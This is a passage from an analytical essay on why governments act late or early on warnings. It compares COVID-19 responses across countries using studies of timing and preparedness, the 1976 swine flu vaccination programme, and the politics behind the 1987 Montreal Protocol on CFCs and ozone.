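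In March Trump told Woodward, "I wanted to always play it down", explaining that he didn't want to create a panic. If he meant what he said in private on 7 February, he believed in the danger and understated it for political or economic reasons. But his remarks to a journalist didn't commit him to anything, and he may have believed different things on different days. His policy decisions are also mixed evidence, since he restricted travel from China early but then asked Congress for far too little money. The Senate committee's Democratic majority judged that his administration's initial actions "did not reflect the severity of the crisis". Incentives seem to have mattered more in Washington than in London, where ministers were mostly slow to grasp what their advisers were telling them.

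### The American test kits

One early American failure, a faulty COVID-19 test, had little to do with doubt about the threat. CDC scientists designed the test within about ten days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January, and the agency began sending kits to state and local laboratories in the first week of February. Most of the laboratories soon found that one of the test's three components gave positive results on virus-free samples. CDC researchers later traced the faults to contamination during manufacture and a design flaw.

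Hospital and university laboratories that had made their own tests could have filled the gap. But once the health secretary declared a public health emergency, they needed emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use those tests, and few got it. The FDA didn't relax the rule until 29 February, so for most of the month the country depended on the CDC's test, which didn't work. By 26 February the CDC had tested fewer than 500 people, not counting those flown home from abroad.

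With so few tests, officials reserved them for people who had been to China or met a known patient. This rule could detect imported cases but almost no spread within the United States. In late February, a woman in northern California waited days for a test because she met neither condition. She turned out to be the country's first known case with no traceable source.

Limited testing can mislead a government about the size of an outbreak. Suppose infections double every three days and testing finds one in twenty. When the official count is 50, there are 1,000 actual infections. If ministers wait to act until the count reaches 1,000, they will act 13 days later, when there are 20,000 actual infections.

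A shortage of tests therefore makes an outbreak look smaller to leaders than it is. The UK Inquiry found the same effect in Britain, where limited testing kept decision makers from seeing how far the virus had spread. This added to the effect of what Hallett called misleading assurances that the country was ready. Weak capacity thus caused some of the disbelief of February 2020. It can't have caused all of it, because ministers received worst-case forecasts that didn't depend on British or American tests.

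### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January, within a day of the United States. A week later, with four known cases, its disease control agency called about twenty companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and asked them for a test. It authorised the first one on 4 February. By 10 March the country had tested about 200,000 people.

South Korea had been slower in 2015, when a single traveller brought MERS home from the Middle East. The virus spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. At first the government refused to name the hospitals, so patients kept going to them. The country did not lack wealth or scientific expertise at the time.

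The reforms that followed were specific:

- The legislature amended the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act to let investigators obtain patients' phone locations and card payments, and to oblige the government to publish where patients had been.
- The head of the disease control agency rose to the rank of vice-minister, and the agency got an emergency operations centre that worked around the clock.
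- A new procedure allowed regulators to approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. This was the procedure they used on 4 February 2020.
- Hospitals added isolation rooms, and the government built up a network of public and private laboratories, the part of the system that Hallett singled out.

In 2003, an outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), another coronavirus disease, forced Taiwan's authorities to seal off a Taipei hospital with more than a thousand people inside. In response to the outbreak, Taiwan rewrote its Communicable Disease Control Act and in 2004 opened a National Health Command Center, which brought epidemic control together in one place. It also designated hospitals for infectious diseases and expanded laboratory testing. Officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers on 31 December 2019, and they activated the epidemic command centre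 on 20 January, the day before the first confirmed case. Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

MERS and SARS changed beliefs as well as laws and laboratories. Officials became convinced that a coronavirus could paralyse a modern health system, and politicians learned that voters punish a slow response. Hallett was also struck that officials in East Asia believed they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure. In the model's terms, both p and e had risen. Christopher Wormald, the senior civil servant at Britain's health department, said the key difference was South Korea's ability to contain a much larger outbreak. Hallett and Wormald are probably both right, since few governments will pay for mass contact tracing if they think it can't work.

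Britain, by contrast, had one confirmed case of SARS. Its exercise that year produced advice on contact tracing, quarantine, border checks and spare hospital capacity, much of which the country would need in 2020. The 2009 swine flu turned out to be mild, and Hallett thinks this gave the UK's governments a false sense of security.

### Swine flu, 1976

A government that believes in a threat and acts quickly can also go wrong. In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught an influenza virus that resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. On 13 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, recommended vaccinating nearly the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress voted $135 million for it within about three weeks. When insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, Congress passed a law making the federal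 government liable for claims. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks.

The pandemic never came, and the government suspended the programme in December after some vaccinated people developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal.

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg studied the affair for the next health secretary and published their account, *The Swine Flu Affair*, in 1978. They found that specialists were overconfident in theories based on meagre evidence, and that health officials were eager to make their political superiors do the right thing. Nobody had asked the experts for a probability until Neustadt and Fineberg did, and the answers ranged from about 2% to 20%. Ford had heard only that there was a strong possibility. He was also fighting Ronald Reagan for the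 Republican nomination, and would have had no defence if he had rejected the memo and people had died.

Those odds could still justify the programme. At 2%, spending $135 million is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $6.75 billion in pandemic losses, and at 20% the threshold falls to $675 million. A severe pandemic could well have cost more than either, though this calculation ignores the vaccine's side effects. Neustadt and Fineberg's better criticism is that officials decided too much at once, when they could have ordered the vaccine in March and put off the decision to inject it until the virus appeared somewhere else.

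The episode is evidence that governments can act fast. Within seven months a divided government, with a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, secured the money, the vaccine and the legal authority it had lacked. It had one great advantage over its successors in 2020, because manufacturers already knew how to make an influenza vaccine. Sencer lost his job because of the government's speed, which can't have encouraged later officials to sound an alarm early.

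### What governments have built and dismantled since

Britain has replaced Public Health England with the UK Health Security Agency, and in 2021 it opened a National Situation Centre to gather data during emergencies. By June 2025 ministers were reporting progress on Hallett's first set of recommendations and considered the one on publishing preparedness reports complete (UK Government, 2025). That autumn they held Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise that, unlike Cygnus, started with the emergence of a new virus. In March 2026 the government published its response to the report on decision-making (UK Government, 2026).

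Physical capacity has fared worse. The weekly infection survey, which scientists abroad had admired, stopped in 2023, and the government closed its largest testing laboratory. Hallett later advised keeping the essential structure of the test-and-trace systems. In March 2026 she reported that the NHS had entered the pandemic short of staff and beds and had "only just coped" with COVID-19, according to The Independent's *Covid-19 inquiry latest* (2026).

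South Korea turned its disease control centre into a more independent agency in September 2020. The United States has gone in the other direction. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, but the second Trump administration left it largely unstaffed. In 2025 the administration cut thousands of jobs at HHS and cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that arrived fastest in 2020. The country left the World Health Organization in January 2026. The organisation's other members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed its hardest part, on sharing virus samples and the vaccines made from them.

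More than a million Americans died of COVID-19, so these cuts are unlikely to stem from ignorance that pandemics happen. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., defended the vaccine decision by arguing that mRNA vaccines do not protect well against respiratory infections. Most specialists disagree, but his argument, like the British strategy of 2011, is about whether the remedy works.

### The four questions

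1. **Who received the warning, and when?** In both countries it reached the top. Theresa May discussed the results of Cygnus in 2017, and Trump heard from his national security adviser in January 2020. The lessons of Exercise Alice got no further than the health officials who had drawn them up.

2. **What did they believe?** British leaders believed in pandemic influenza, doubted that anyone could contain a virus and overrated their own readiness. In February 2020 Johnson behaved like a man who did not expect a catastrophe. Trump's private remarks suggest that he understood the danger better than he admitted.

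3. **What could they have done?** In the years before, they could have copied much of South Korea's system, at a price that was large but small beside the cost of the pandemic. In February 2020 neither government could have tested on the Korean scale, and the American kits would have failed under any president. Both could have told people to keep apart two or three weeks earlier.

4. **What changed just before they acted?** In Britain the estimate of how many people already had the virus changed, while staff, equipment and legal powers stayed nearly the same. In South Korea and Taiwan an earlier epidemic had changed belief, capacity and incentives together, so those two successes cannot show which of the three mattered most.

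## Did more capable states respond faster to COVID-19?

South Korea and Taiwan alone cannot show whether belief, capacity or incentives made governments act quickly in 2020, but a larger sample might. COVID-19 reached dozens of countries within a few weeks, and researchers recorded when each government closed schools or told people to stay at home. In Europe, governments with better staff, hospitals and plans mostly acted later, the opposite of what we would expect if lack of capacity was the main cause of delay.

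### The measures

The World Bank's government effectiveness score rates how well a government delivers public services and manages its operations. According to *Governance in Crisis* (Abdel-Motaal and Chun, 2025), the bank compiles this score and five related ones from more than 30 sources, including surveys and expert assessments. The score largely measures a government's reputation for competence, which may be a poor guide to how it handles an unfamiliar emergency.

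The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores countries out of 100 on how well prepared they are for epidemics. It covers prevention, early detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and a country's wider exposure to risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Economist Intelligence Unit and a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University published it in October 2019, with the United States in first place.

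The Oxford stringency index rates each country's response to COVID-19 daily, from 0 to 100. It averages nine scores, eight for restrictions such as school closures and travel controls and one for public information campaigns. *The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level and timing* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) found that countries typically took 20 days from their first reported case to pass 80. The index leaves out testing and contact tracing, so a country that relied on those, as South Korea did, can look lax.

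### School closures and lockdowns in Europe

*Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) covers up to 31 countries: the EU members, Britain, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland. It records when each government announced national school closures and when it announced a national lockdown, up to 1 April 2020.

The study measured delay in two ways. The first was the number of confirmed cases a country had when its government acted, which the study analysed with ordinary regression. The second was the number of days from the first confirmed case until the government acted. For this it used a survival model, a method from medical research that estimates how each characteristic changes the chance that a government that has not yet acted will do so next. The model can include governments that had still not acted when the study ended. The two methods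 mostly identified the same governments as slow.

Countries one standard deviation higher in government effectiveness had nearly three times as many confirmed cases when they closed their schools. If cases were doubling every three days, that is a delay of nearly five days. Richer countries were also slower, as were those with higher health spending, less corruption or higher GHS scores. Governments that routinely consulted outside experts early in policymaking were slower too. Having a recently updated pandemic plan did not have the effect that Toshkov and colleagues expected.

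Governments with a separate health ministry acted sooner, and those whose health minister was a doctor closed schools at about a quarter as many cases as others did, other things being equal. A doctor presumably needs less persuading that an epidemic is dangerous, so their earlier closures may be due to belief as much as expertise.

### Why might capable governments wait?

Toshkov and colleagues suggest that less effective governments acted quickly because they knew they could not handle a major health crisis, while more effective ones were falsely confident that they could deal with the consequences later. In the model p × L × e > C, good hospitals reduce L, the loss a government expects, so the government needs a higher p before it orders closures.

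Countries with more hospital beds acted faster, which counts against this explanation and is the opposite of what the paper predicted. After adjustment for national income, hospital or intensive care beds, and the date of the first case, government effectiveness one standard deviation higher was associated with about twice as many cases at school closure, compared with three times as many before adjustment. Only one of the two estimates was significant at the 5% level. So confidence in hospitals may be part of the explanation, but bed numbers are a poor proxy for what ministers felt confident about.

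Toshkov and colleagues write that some Eastern European governments that had acted early and come through the spring of 2020 well became overconfident, and restricted movement too late in the second wave that autumn. Their capacity had probably changed little in six months, so overconfidence fits the delay better than a lack of capacity does. But the public was also tired, which made it harder to win support for a second lockdown.

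Capable European states may also have responded more slowly because they were freer, and governments in freer countries hesitate to confine people or face more legal obstacles. Countries with higher freedom scores were slower, but freedom and trust between citizens are so closely correlated in Europe that the study could not estimate their effects separately. Coalitions, minority governments and second chambers made no clear difference, perhaps because most governments took emergency powers. Decentralised countries were slower, which suggests that divided authority caused some delay.

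The virus also reached some of the more capable countries first, when there were few foreign lockdowns to copy. For each day later that a country found its first case, it had about 7% fewer cases when it closed its schools. Early arrival doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the estimate for effectiveness already controls for the date of the first case.

Better testing can also make a government look slower. Suppose two governments close schools when each country has 3,000 infections, but one has detected a tenth of them and the other a thirtieth. The first has 300 confirmed cases and the second 100, so the government with better testing seems to have waited for three times as many infections. Toshkov and colleagues reply that their method needs only a correlation between confirmed and undetected cases. But a correlation isn't enough if capable states detect a larger share of infections,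 and *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more completely.

Counting days from the first case could introduce the same bias if more capable countries detected that case sooner. But *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found no good relationship between preparedness scores and how quickly countries detected their first case.

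Better data could separate these explanations. Researchers can use antibody surveys and later deaths to estimate how many people really had the virus on the day a government acted. If capable states still look slow on that measure, testing isn't the reason. Comparing countries that found their first case in the same week would remove most of the effect of late arrival. Cabinet minutes would show whether ministers were reassured by their hospitals or worried about the law.

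### A model of delay

There is some public evidence that leaders were confident in their health systems. On 10 March 2020 the leaders of Spain and France each presented a strong health system as the best preparation for the virus, and still maintained that lockdowns were unnecessary. *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses* (Bel, Gasulla and Mazaira‐Font, 2021) cites these statements in support of a formal model of government delay.

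In this model, a government chooses between soft measures, such as airport checks, and hard ones, such as closing shops, without knowing how fast the virus spreads or how many patients its hospitals can treat. Suppose 1,000 people are infected, hospitals can treat 2,000, and infections triple in each period under soft measures but stay level under hard ones. The government plans one period of each. If it starts with hard measures, infections stay at 1,000 and then rise to 3,000, so hospitals are 1,000 patients over their limit in the second period only. If it starts with soft measures, infections rise to 3,000 and stay there, so hospitals are 1,000 patients over their limit in both periods. Delaying the hard measures is therefore worse, because the economic cost is the same in either order.

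A rational government that expects its hospitals to collapse should therefore act at once. Bel and colleagues conclude that governments that delayed underestimated the risk or trusted their health systems too much. The argument is weaker for a government unsure whether it will ever need strict measures, since if it waits, it may not have to impose them.

They tested the model on the 36 members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, and measured delay by the number of confirmed cases per million people when a government first had at least two hard measures in place. Countries that spent 10% more per head on health had about 20% more cases when they acted. The number of cases fell by nearly half for each foreign government that had already imposed hard measures when a country found its first case. Countries that depended more on trade and tourism also tended to act later. Those two factors together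 accounted for 37% of the model's predictive power, compared with about 27% for health spending and 20% for other countries' hard measures.

So fear of economic damage, which raises C, seems to have mattered at least as much as confidence in hospitals. Governments facing an election appeared to respond faster, but that effect disappeared when Bel and colleagues added nine more European countries.

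### A study that found the opposite

Abdel-Motaal and Chun compared countries worldwide and grouped them by government effectiveness and the quality of their regulation. Within ten days of the first case, 24 of 42 high-scoring countries had closed their schools (57%), compared with 23 of 55 low-scoring ones (42%). The high-scoring countries were slower to restrict international travel.

| | Toshkov and colleagues | Bel and colleagues | Abdel-Motaal and Chun |
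|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 31 in Europe | 36 in the OECD | Worldwide |
| Capacity | Government effectiveness, among others | Health spending per head | Government effectiveness and regulatory quality |
| More capable governments | Slower | Slower | Faster to close schools |
| Federal states | Slower | Faster | Not tested |
| High-trust societies | Slower | No clear difference | Not tested |

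The studies may conflict partly because they cover different ranges of countries. Very weak states might be slow because they can't organise a closure, while among states that can, extra capacity might make governments more confident and so slower to act. Nobody has tested this properly, and the worldwide study is too weak to establish the first effect. Its comparisons of timing don't control for income or the date the virus arrived, and the figures in its analysis-of-variance table are inconsistent with one another. It is also unclear how the study treated governments that closed schools before finding any cases, and if it left them out, it excluded some of the fastest responders.

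The findings on federal states may differ because the studies defined a response differently. Toshkov and colleagues counted only national measures, whereas Bel and colleagues also counted some that did not apply nationwide, so early action by a few regions could make a federal country look fast.

### Did preparedness save lives?

Countries that acted sooner tended to control their outbreaks sooner. In Ma and colleagues' sample of 148 countries, reaching a stringency score of 80 one day sooner after the first case was associated with new cases peaking about two-thirds of a day sooner. But the number of deaths also depended on many factors that governments could not change in 2020.

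In early comparisons, better-prepared countries seemed to do no better than others, or even worse. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and Britain, those with higher GHS preparedness scores at first had more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed to −0.55 by July 2021, so findings from a study that ended in the summer of 2020 would not have held for the following year.

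*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough attempt to correct for age and under-reporting. It used estimates of true infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021. Age structure alone explained about 47% of the variation in the share of infected people who died, so raw comparisons make rich countries look worse because their populations are older. After adjusting for age, income and other background conditions, the study found no meaningful link between GHS scores and either infections or the death rate among the infected. Government effectiveness didn't predict either outcome.

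Under-reporting can make a badly hit country look successful. *Why were some countries more successful than others* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists Bolivia as losing only seven years of life per 100,000 people by early January 2021, which is probably less than one death per 100,000. Bollyky and colleagues put its death rate by September 2021 at more than 400 per 100,000. The later date explains some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

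Abdel-Motaal and Chun found fewer deaths in well-governed countries, but they didn't adjust for age. They also found slightly fewer deaths in badly governed countries than in middling ones, and attributed this to under-reporting.

Excess deaths, the number above what earlier years would predict, avoid much of this problem. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calculated them for 59 countries. Countries with higher GHS scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly disappeared when the paper analysed rich countries and emerging economies separately. The index seems to partly measure wealth. Only its scores for early detection and general exposure to risk were significantly linked to excess deaths in 2021. The paper used the index's 2021 edition, so the scores may partly reflect what countries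 did after the virus arrived.

### Trust

Trust predicted infections better than any preparedness score did. Bollyky and colleagues found that survey answers on whether most people can be trusted explained about 16% of the variation in infection rates, while trust in government explained about 7%. If the relationship is causal, raising trust between citizens to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 40% of the world's infections. Causation is far from certain, because trust is lower in unequal and corrupt countries, and inequality or corruption could have caused the higher infection rates instead.

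Trust was also linked to higher vaccination rates, but not to how many infected people died. This makes sense if trust works mainly by getting people to follow advice.

High public trust may also explain why some European countries were slow to impose rules without necessarily doing worse. A government has less need to order people to stay at home if they will do so when asked, so a late lockdown in such a country is weak evidence of disbelief. Trust is arguably part of capacity too, since it helps a government carry out its decisions, but the usual preparedness scores don't capture it well.

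### American governors

American states allow a rough test of the role of belief because their institutions are similar and their governors made most of the decisions about closures. In *Pandemic Politics*, Adolph, Amano and colleagues (2020) tracked when each of the 50 states announced five measures, including limits on gatherings and stay-at-home orders. All else equal, Republican governors acted about two days later than Democratic ones, and party predicted timing better than anything else in the model. An epidemic growing by 8% to 26% a day is 17% to 59% larger after two days.

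Differences in capacity are unlikely to explain a gap between the parties, but incentives plausibly could. Republican voters were less likely to see the virus as a threat, so a Republican governor who believed the experts had less to gain by acting. An earlier version of *Pandemic Politics* reported that governors of states with more Trump supporters were also slower, which suggests that voters' views mattered as well as the governor's own.

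*Chance elections, social distancing restrictions, and Kentucky's early COVID-19 experience* (Courtemanche, Garuccio and colleagues, 2021) examines a state where an extremely close election put a Democrat in the governor's office just before the virus appeared, although Republicans easily won every other statewide race. An unusually quick response in Kentucky would therefore be hard to attribute to voters' politics, but it could still reflect what the governor's own party expected of him.

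Even in the United States, early death rates were a poor measure of states' policies. Republican-led states had fewer deaths per head until July 2020, when the pattern reversed, according to *Associations between governor political affiliation and COVID-19 cases and deaths*. The virus had first entered the country mainly through Democratic-led states.

### What the correlations leave open

None of these studies measured what ministers or governors believed. They use health spending as a proxy for confidence and party as a proxy for doubt, but both also reflect many other things. Toshkov and colleagues also tested more than twenty characteristics, mostly one at a time, on at most 31 countries, so one or two of their results could easily be due to chance. Bollyky and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring much stronger evidence for each of their 28 factors.

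The effect of foreign lockdowns in the OECD study suggests that governments also copied one another. Countries that closed their schools because a neighbour did are not independent evidence of whether capacity produces speed. An average across countries also can't explain a particular delay, because Britain may have been slow for largely different reasons than Spain. A more direct test would follow each government through the spring of 2020 and check whether it acted when its own forecasts worsened, when it obtained more COVID-19 tests, or when its neighbours locked down.

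## Why did governments act on ozone before the science was settled?

Governments mostly acted late on COVID-19, but they agreed to protect the ozone layer before anyone had shown that it was thinning over an inhabited region. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans. Even so, the treaty came 13 years after the first warning, and governments stalled for part of that time.

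### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Small amounts of it in the stratosphere absorb much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts.

CFCs neither burn nor poison people, which is why manufacturers liked them. They are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. The chlorine then reacts with ozone:

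Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Some CFCs last for a century, so chlorine can keep accumulating for decades even if emissions stop growing, and a government that waits for visible damage cannot quickly undo it.

### From the first warning to the treaty

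The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory in *Nature* in 1974. Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier, estimating that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 7,000 extra cases a year, according to Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*.

American consumers acted before their government and cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and thereby endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove harm first. In 1978 the EPA used another law to ban CFCs in most aerosols, which cost little because other propellants existed. In 1980 it proposed extending the limits to other uses, but little happened for about three years.

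In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that spring ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Satellites had recorded the loss too, but their software treated readings that low as errors.

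The Montreal Protocol froze CFC use and required industrialised countries to halve it from mid-1998. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator, later told a Senate committee that the evidence was still thin at the time (Benedick, 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live, and the few ground-level readings of ultraviolet radiation had fallen. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

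The proof came soon after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. About two weeks later, an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, found that ozone had already declined over the populated northern hemisphere. In London in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and industrialised countries later brought the date forward to the end of 1995.

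### Did policy follow the beliefs of the EPA's leaders?

If disbelief caused the American pause, we would expect policy to have stopped and restarted when the people in charge changed, while the agency's capacity stayed about the same.

| Years | Head of the EPA | Predicted ozone loss | Policy on CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–81 | Douglas Costle | Up to 16% | Banned most aerosols; proposed wider limits |
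| 1981–83 | Anne Gorsuch | Falling to 2–4% | Very little |
| 1983–85 | William Ruckelshaus | 2–4% | Backed an international aerosol ban |
| 1985–89 | Lee Thomas | Large, if production kept growing | Sought a near-total phase-out |

The agency had the same legal powers throughout, and a staff shortage is a poor explanation for the pause. Staff numbers fell from about 13,000 in 1980 to fewer than 11,000 in 1983, but policy restarted when the agency was at its smallest.

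A second explanation for the pause is that the science had become less alarming, so even an administrator with no objection to regulation might have waited. In its reports, the National Academy of Sciences put the likely ozone loss at 2–4%, when researchers had previously expected 10–15% (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In 1982, members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then.

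The restart in 1983 is better evidence, since the estimates were still low. Sunstein thinks Ruckelshaus replacing Gorsuch contributed to it. But the new policy asked other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols, which the United States had already done, so it cost Americans almost nothing. Costlier proposals came only after the ozone hole was discovered. By then the EPA also faced a legal deadline, because the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued it in 1984 for not following up its 1980 proposal.

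So a change of leadership was enough to restart diplomacy that required little of the government, but probably not enough to restart domestic regulation. The Reagan administration's doubts were also as much about regulation in general as about ozone. In the model p × L × e > C, an official can accept the scientists' estimate of the probability of harm (p) and still block a rule because he thinks its cost (C) is higher than they do.

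### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

The American negotiators wanted eventual cuts of about 95%, but in early 1987 other administration officials tried to reverse that position. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the president, was sceptical of aggressive controls, and some officials would accept a freeze but no reductions. According to Benedick, his opponents tried to have him dismissed and argued that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The press and Congress ridiculed this idea. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask the president for strong action.

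A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers did much to settle the argument. It concluded that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, whether one used the EPA's estimate of the cost or the industry's. Ronald Reagan then sided with the negotiators. The EPA's own figures for the United States, as Sunstein gives them, were similarly one-sided:

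| Billions of 1985 dollars | Montreal Protocol | United States acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

These figures help explain why the government did not need settled science. If the projected harm was worth $3,575 billion and preventing it cost $21 billion, the treaty was worth its cost to anyone who thought the theory had more than a 0.6% chance of being right. To reject the treaty on these grounds, an official would have had to be almost certain that Molina and Rowland were wrong.

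American action alone also passed the test, but its benefits would not have lasted. The EPA expected that without controls the ozone layer would be 15.7% thinner by 2050 and 50% thinner by 2100. Acting alone, the United States would have reduced those losses only to 10.4% and 49%, because other countries' emissions were growing. With the treaty, the EPA expected a loss of 1.2% in 2100.

The benefits were open to dispute. The EPA, which had an interest in a favourable result, counted more than five million American skin cancer deaths avoided by 2165. A 1997 Canadian study, which Sunstein adapts, estimated only 333,500 deaths avoided worldwide by 2060. Presumably most of the American benefit lay in the distant future, so its present value depended heavily on the discount rate. At 5% a year, a dollar of benefit a century away is worth less than one cent today. But even 1% of the estimated benefits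 would have exceeded the costs.

### DuPont changes sides

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, fought regulation in the 1970s, although it promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health. Its scientists had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs, and the company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s.

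In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss under almost every assumption. That September the company came out in favour of international limits, but it still held that the science justified a cap but not immediate cuts. On 4 March 1988 its chairman wrote to senators that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Greenpeace quotes the phrase in *Du Pont*, a hostile history of the company. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

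DuPont said it had followed the science. In a position statement, the company wrote that it had earlier thought there was time for research, because the theory predicted slow depletion and world production was not growing. Production was growing again by the mid-1980s, which fits the timing of the first change. The second announcement came nine days after the panel's report, which also suggests that evidence mattered.

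But DuPont also stood to gain. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories and low prices. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and few companies could make them. No customer would pay that much while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. A manager later said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that firms in this business earn money at the beginning and the end of a product's life.

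Profit alone cannot explain DuPont's timing, since both the substitutes and the poor margins were several years old by 1986. Strict American regulation had become more likely, and Steed and the head of the industry's lobby group thought it inevitable unless companies acted first. DuPont preferred a moderate treaty that also bound its European rivals. The treaty's supporters were lucky that DuPont, their largest potential opponent, could make money from it.

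### Why did Europe resist?

Britain and France had the same scientific information as the United States. A joint assessment published in 1986 drew on about 150 scientists from several countries, and the European Commission co-sponsored it. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole. Britain also had the officials and the legal means to restrict a chemical that a handful of firms produced. Lack of capacity therefore explains very little of the difference.

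European leaders said the danger was unproven and accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". They also had more to lose economically. Europe had become the largest source of CFC emissions after the American ban, and much of its output still went into aerosols. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. Company executives sat on official delegations. Benedick recalls finding a European Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer.

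Each side's proposals matched its interests. Before 1985 the United States and its allies wanted an aerosol ban, which they already had. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. It already had one, which left its factories plenty of room to increase output. Canada, Finland, Norway and New Zealand, where the industry was small, joined the Americans in seeking strict controls. The Europeans suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes.

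Incentives explain this pattern better than a difference in the evidence does, but they may have worked by influencing what governments believed. Benedick thinks some governments let commercial interests shape how they read the science. He also alleges that Britain stopped funding its Antarctic ozone team in 1985 for political reasons, and that American chemical companies made up the shortfall. If that is true, the British government preferred not to know, but Benedick negotiated against that government.

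The United States acted despite having an even larger manufacturer than Britain's ICI, so a powerful manufacturer was not enough to stop a government. The American public had worried about ozone since the 1970s, whereas most Europeans were fairly indifferent, so European ministers took little political risk in supporting their industries. Britain changed its position between 1988 and 1990, after the evidence had become stronger and ICI had seen a market for substitutes. Because the evidence and incentives changed together, Britain's case cannot show which mattered more.

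### Diplomats, experts or national interest?

Sunstein attributes the American position mainly to national interest, drawing heavily on the economist Scott Barrett, whose *Environment and Statecraft* makes a similar argument. The cost-benefit figures support this explanation. But the United States had the same interest in its citizens' health in 1981, when it did nothing. Officials later changed their estimate of that interest, and the estimate depended on scientists. The theory also fits Britain poorly. Britons get skin cancer too, and nobody showed that CFC exports were worth more than their health. ICI's interest explains British policy better than the national interest does, and Sunstein allows that the Europeans may have misjudged their costs and benefits.

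Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who gathered information and passed it to governments and manufacturers. This helps explain where the estimates came from. But the explanation is partly circular, because the network as listed in *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* includes Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte, and a group containing the American negotiators would be expected to influence the American position. The list also includes Joseph Farman, who led the British team that found the hole, yet the British government still opposed controls, which suggests that experts needed allies inside government.

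National interest made a strong treaty possible but did not guarantee one. Benedick stresses science and diplomacy, and insists that the treaty was "by no means inevitable". He had an obvious stake in that view, but the dispute of 1987 supports it. The political scientist Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), likewise credits activist American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad.

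Parson's account is most useful for the years after 1987, when the treaty set up panels of experts, many of them from industry, to report on which uses of CFCs companies could give up and how soon. Their work addressed belief in the remedy, the e and C of the model. Their findings were often more encouraging than anyone had expected. Electronics firms, for example, replaced a CFC solvent with water-based cleaning or found that they could skip the cleaning. These findings explain better than the ozone hole why governments could move from agreeing to halve CFCs to agreeing to abolish them in under three years.

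Governments acted before industry had the capacity to comply, since the original targets were beyond the best technology available in 1987. The prospect of a ban then gave companies a reason to develop that capacity. If governments had waited for substitutes, they would probably have waited a long time, as DuPont's abandoned research suggests.

### Paying poorer countries to take part

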